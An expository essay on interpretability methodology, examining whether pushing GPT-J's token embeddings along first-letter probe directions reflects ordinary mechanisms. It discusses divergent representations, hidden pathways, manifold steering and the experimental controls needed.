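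For the same reason, the superellipse test can't use first letters as its measure. Suppose GPT-J's logits responded linearly when an embedding was pushed equally towards D and W. Only the component along each direction would raise that letter's logit, so the mixture would have to be about 1.41 times as long as a pure push before GPT-J chose either letter. Having to choose one letter would therefore make the boundary a square, the shape that indicates fully independent thresholds, even though the network in this example has no error correction. A version of the test for first-letter directions would have to measure how far GPT-J's late activations move instead.

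## What unnatural embeddings can show about ordinary ones

GPT-J receives text only through 50,257 fixed vectors, and a pushed embedding is not one of them. The pushback experiments therefore measure how GPT-J responds to inputs that no text can produce. Researchers run them to learn how GPT-J finds the first letter of " peace" in an ordinary prompt, but the results apply to that case only if GPT-J uses the same mechanism for the altered vector as for the original.

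The problem is worse for token embeddings than for activations in later layers. The activation at a word depends on the text before it, so a slightly shifted activation might well occur in another text. The embedding of " peace" is the same in every text, so any push takes it out of distribution.

### How unusual is too unusual?

A standard that accepts only exact token embeddings rules out every edit, which is stricter than necessary. Training changed the embeddings slightly at each step while also adjusting the layers that use them, so GPT-J probably still works with small deviations. Looser standards compare an edited vector with the vocabulary as a whole.

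One such standard is the convex hull of the token embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages:

Σ αᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

In 4,096 dimensions, nearly every token is a corner of the token cloud's hull, because no other token lies as far from the centroid in that token's direction. In three dimensions, by contrast, most points in a cloud lie inside its hull. A move from a corner token stays inside the hull only if it goes towards other tokens. A first-letter direction doesn't point from one token to another, so in the idealised round cloud even a short push along it leaves the hull. Yet the hull contains the average of any ten unrelated tokens, which lies only about 0.32 from the centroid and doesn't represent any word.

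| Standard | What it allows in GPT-J | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token embedding | 50,257 vectors | excludes every edit |
| Usual distance from the centroid (0.9 to 1.1) | pushes of up to about 0.45 on a typical token | also allows random points that get stock definitions |
| Convex hull | all weighted averages of tokens | excludes most short pushes but allows the centroid |
| Usual similarity and length | a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more with the original, and a length near 2 | allows changes as large as the difference between two unrelated words |

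An embedding can also meet these standards while having an extreme value along the one direction that the experiment changes. The earlier illustrative token has a component of 0.10 along its first-letter direction, and we again assume that the average over all tokens is −0.04. At k = 5 the component becomes −0.40. The altered embedding still has a length of 2.04, a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original and a distance from the centroid of about 1.05, all of which look ordinary. But in a round cloud of radius 1, components along any fixed direction have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so the altered component would be about 23 standard deviations below the average. Even reflection, which changes the component to −0.10, would put it about four standard deviations below.

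Token embeddings probably spread more widely along a letter direction than they would if they varied equally in all directions, because tokens differ in their letters. Anyone with the embeddings and the probes could measure this spread and count the real tokens whose component along that direction is as low as the altered embedding's. That count would be a more useful standard than the four in the table, though it would still miss unusual combinations of components.

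### Hidden pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a general account of the problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. For each class of inputs, they consider the set of vectors that the network produces from real data. If an intervention is meant to turn a vector into one of class K but the result lies outside the set for K, they call the result divergent.

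Divergence is easy to produce. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another. If both lie on the edge, the new point can be as far as r√2 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always contain the new point. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned components between inputs. All three produced sets of activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was.

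Some divergence is harmless. If the next step multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the edit doesn't change the result. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a component and not its size. GPT-J's answers don't fit that case, since most stay the same when the sign flips at k = 2 but change after longer pushes.

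The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. These are neurons, directions or larger parts of a network that are inactive for all natural vectors in a given context but affect the output after an intervention. Their worked example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

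The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Each class has two natural vectors. The average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this difference to each B vector to turn it into an A.

| Vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
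| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A vectors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edited vectors count as A, but the edit of (0, 0, 1, 0) succeeds only through u₃, which is zero for all four natural vectors. Its success is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises an A, and it doesn't confirm that the network does so by the direction used in the edit.

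Grant and colleagues find that the effect disappears when the edited vector is moved to the nearest point in the convex hull of the A vectors, and they take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. The last row of the table weakens that argument. Both edited vectors move to the average of the two A vectors, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A either. The check would therefore fail even for an edit that reached the exact centre of the class. The activity of u₃ is better evidence of a hidden pathway.

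An edit may also have effects that appear only in another context. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With the unedited vectors, the network switches from A to C when the signal exceeds 1.25. After the edit through u₃, it switches at 0.75, so tests that used only weaker signals would miss the change.

GPT-J could have hidden pathways of this kind. At large k, an embedding points further away from its first-letter direction than any token's embedding does, and some neuron might respond only to embeddings like that. The wrong answers usually match another letter in the word, so ordinary spelling information still influences the output, but such a neuron could have suppressed the original letter.

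Token embeddings offer an unusually good way to check whether a push moves neurons outside their natural range. The feed-forward network in GPT-J's first layer reads only the normalised embedding at its own position, so real tokens can produce only 50,257 sets of neuron values. A researcher could compute each neuron's complete natural range and list the neurons that leave it after a push. Later layers depend on context, so a researcher would have to estimate their ranges from samples of text.

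### Training edits to stay close to natural vectors

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which components of an activation carry a variable. DAS swaps those components between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Ordinary DAS training rewards only the correct output, no matter how unnatural the vector that produces it is.

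Grant and colleagues add a penalty for divergence. They average natural vectors that already have the values the edit should produce. Calling this average c and the edited vector ĥ, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

The penalty is lower when the edited vector is close to the natural average and points in the same direction. In an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the share of swaps that produced the predicted output.

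Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the components carrying the variables. The data were artificial vectors in ten classes, with two informative dimensions and 16 of noise. Divergence along the informative dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by earth mover's distance, the average distance the edited points would have to move to match the natural ones. The swaps still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. When they learned the components on one group of classes and tested them on another, runs with lower divergence tended to have better results, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation across 30 training runs. These runs pooled three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of the relation.

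The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues don't have a general method for separating harmful from harmless divergence. The penalty is also hard to apply to first letters, because no token means "peace" but begins with N, so there is no natural vector to aim for. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens that begin with N would give a target without the meaning of "peace".

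Changing only certain components suits letters better. One could set the components along the letter directions to values typical of tokens beginning with N and leave the rest of " peace" unchanged. For the illustrative token, the push along its own letter's direction would be close to the k = 1.4 calculated earlier.

### Straight lines and curves

A straight push can leave the natural set even when it starts and ends inside it. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22 per cent as far from the centre as the days are. A model that never produces activations near the centre has not been trained to handle them.

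In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Weekdays and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves.

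They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two answers, either on a straight line or along the curve, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint in some tasks, unrelated tokens together became more probable than any single answer.

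Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and adding up the distance from this curve along each path. They defined the distance between distributions p and q as −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
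| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Part of this advantage is built into the method, because the curve from Monday to Thursday runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which give those answers. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a less circular test in the opposite direction. They chose a path of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to follow the curve. The resulting paths were still closer to the curve than straight lines were, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

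Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show a more specific side effect of straight-line steering. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the same mean and spread as the list. They then steered activations from lists with a mean of 300 towards those with a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted mean was about 500, but the spread was much too large. Steering along the fitted curve instead moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100.

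Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise different means, but pushing along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 still distorted the distribution. A probe that separated means of 300 and 350 became less accurate at separating neighbouring means further along the curve. A probe can therefore be accurate for the means it was trained on and still give a poor direction for a long push.

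These results support an assumption in Xu and colleagues' theory of steering, that longer straight pushes tend to move activations further from the natural set. But Wurgaft and colleagues studied concepts with a known order, and the numerical task has a continuous scale. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for labels by learning the curved set from activations, though the property still has to vary along a path.

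A token either begins with P or doesn't, so there are no intermediate examples through which to fit a curve. Sarfati and colleagues similarly would not expect the probes for categories such as cats, dogs and horses to blend smoothly into one another. Letters do have an order, and Llama arranges them along a curve for questions such as which letter comes four after M. But that curve describes answers in a late layer, and GPT-J's embeddings may not have one. One could look for it by checking whether the first-letter directions for neighbouring letters are more similar than those for distant ones.

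For properties without an order, regions may be a better guide than curves. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activations into many local regions and steers towards a region's centre instead of adding a fixed direction. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, this worked better than steering with average differences or sparse autoencoder directions in most settings, mainly because the output expressed the target concept more strongly.

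The work on activation plateaus suggests that later layers might correct an unnatural vector. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering succeeds when it moves an activation from one basin, a region where such correction happens, to another. Later layers might therefore work normally after a push to GPT-J's embeddings, but the first layers would still have processed an input that never occurs in text.

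### Reading, changing and using a feature

Even when a probe can predict a property from an embedding's position along a direction, pushing the embedding along that direction might not change the model's answer. If the answer does change, the model still might not use that direction on ordinary text.

A linear regression can recover the number of characters in a token from its embedding, so token length has a feature direction. A model might use this direction to decide where to break lines. Pythia-70M, a small language model, predicts line breaks that keep the lines of a text about equally wide. In an informal test, one experimenter found that removing the length direction from its embeddings had little or no effect on these predictions, and that adding it made no significant difference. Another researcher replied that intervening on the length direction had a large effect on ending lines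 after 80 characters in a different model.

The two reports don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ. The Pythia-70M result also doesn't show that the model ignores the direction. Both people suggested that several directions might encode length. If so, the model could use all of them on ordinary text and still predict the same line breaks when one is removed. GPT-J's correct answers after projection could have the same explanation.

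Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a clearer gap between what probes can read from activations and what changes the model's output. They asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions, showed it its own answers and had it rate its confidence in them. Linear probes could read the confidence rating from activations at many positions in the prompt. Adding a confidence direction at the line break directly after the answer changed the rating, but adding it at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could read confidence there.

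The opposite mismatch is also possible. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and on natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1) give y = 1 and y = −1. An experimenter who copies only h₂ from the second input into the first gets (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. The answer changes to that of the second input, as if h₂ had determined it. A probe could also tell these two inputs apart by h₂ alone. Yet on natural inputs h₂ has no net effect. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real models, but partial cancellation would cause a milder version of the same error.

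### Controls that would show ordinary use

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) includes the random-direction control that the first-letter experiments lack. In its experiments on switching a model's language, each random vector has the same length as the targeted push. The paper also expresses the push as a multiple of the average natural difference between the two languages, so a multiplier of 1 means a shift of ordinary size. A similar unit for letters would be the average difference between tokens that begin with P and tokens that don't. If this difference were 0.14 for the illustrative token's letter, pushback with k = 5 would be about 3.6 times the natural difference.

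Lee and Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 suggest that random directions can be too weak a comparison. A stricter control would use the directions of letters that don't occur in the word. If pushing " peace" away from the Q direction stopped GPT-J from answering "P" as often as an equally long push away from the P direction did, the effect would not be specific to P.

Distance from the centroid needs a separate control, because pushes of equal length can end at different distances. One can return every altered embedding to its original distance,

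x′ = μ + (‖x − μ‖ / ‖x* − μ‖)(x* − μ)

where x* is the altered embedding and μ the centroid. Because this rescaling can itself damage the meaning, as it did after Watkins's random moves, it is fair only if one applies it to the letter push and the control push alike.

A second task, such as defining the word, can reveal damage that the first one misses. Definitions test whether GPT-J still recognizes the word, but not whether it uses the letter direction in other tasks. Acronyms would test the latter. Given a full name such as "World Health Organization" and an opening bracket, GPT-J should often produce the initials. If it uses the same letter direction to do this, pushing the embedding of " Health" away from H should make the second initial less probable.

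Besides retraining probes on the projected embeddings, as suggested earlier, one could train separate probes on different halves of the vocabulary. If their directions are similar, they don't depend on a few memorised tokens.

Kumaran and colleagues show how to check that interventions stay within natural variation. Using 3,000 trials, they compared each disturbed activation with the original, and measured natural variation by comparing activations from different questions at the same position. When they steered activations, replaced them with averages or restored them from an undisturbed run, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.99 and the ratio of lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. For natural pairs, the middle 90 per cent of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for the ratio of lengths.

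The length ratios fit the natural range, but a similarity "above 0.99" is looser than the natural 0.997. A similarity of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, compared with about 4.4 degrees for 0.997. The summary figures therefore don't establish that every disturbance was of ordinary size. Both measures could also miss a large change along one direction, as they would for the illustrative token.

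Their comparison with a control position is more convincing. In one experiment they damaged the embeddings of the answer's tokens, which made the confidence ratings collapse, and then restored the original activation at a single position in layer 25. The damage had changed the activations at the line break and at the next token almost equally (both had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals). Restoring the line break recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4 per cent). A general disturbance of the model would not explain this difference.

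Watkins and Bloom's first-letter experiments have few of these controls.

| Control | In the GPT-J experiments |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | used for definitions, not for first-letter answers |
| Matched distance from the centroid | distances measured after adding letters, but not equalised |
| Second task | definitions of 189 selected words |
| Retrained probes | none reported |
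| Natural range along the letter direction | not reported |

It is well established that first letters can be read from GPT-J's token embeddings, although the highest accuracies were measured on data that included training data. There is also good evidence that moving embeddings along the directions changes GPT-J's answers, especially from the experiment on adding letters, because a general disturbance wouldn't produce the chosen letter.

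It is still unclear whether GPT-J relies on these directions in ordinary text. Most answers changed only at k = 5 or above. At those values, the component along the letter direction is further outside its likely natural range, and hidden pathways become a more plausible explanation for the changes.

Unaltered embeddings would provide a more direct test. Some tokens that begin with P have larger components along the P direction than others. If GPT-J uses the direction, the logit of "P" should exceed those of the other letters by a wider margin for these tokens, after controlling for token length and frequency. A correlation could have other causes, so one could also swap the components of two real P tokens, say 0.05 and 0.20, and leave the rest of each embedding unchanged, which would keep both components within the natural range. If the swap changed the margin by about as much as the correlation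 predicts, it would be much stronger evidence that GPT-J ordinarily uses the direction than any result from a long push.
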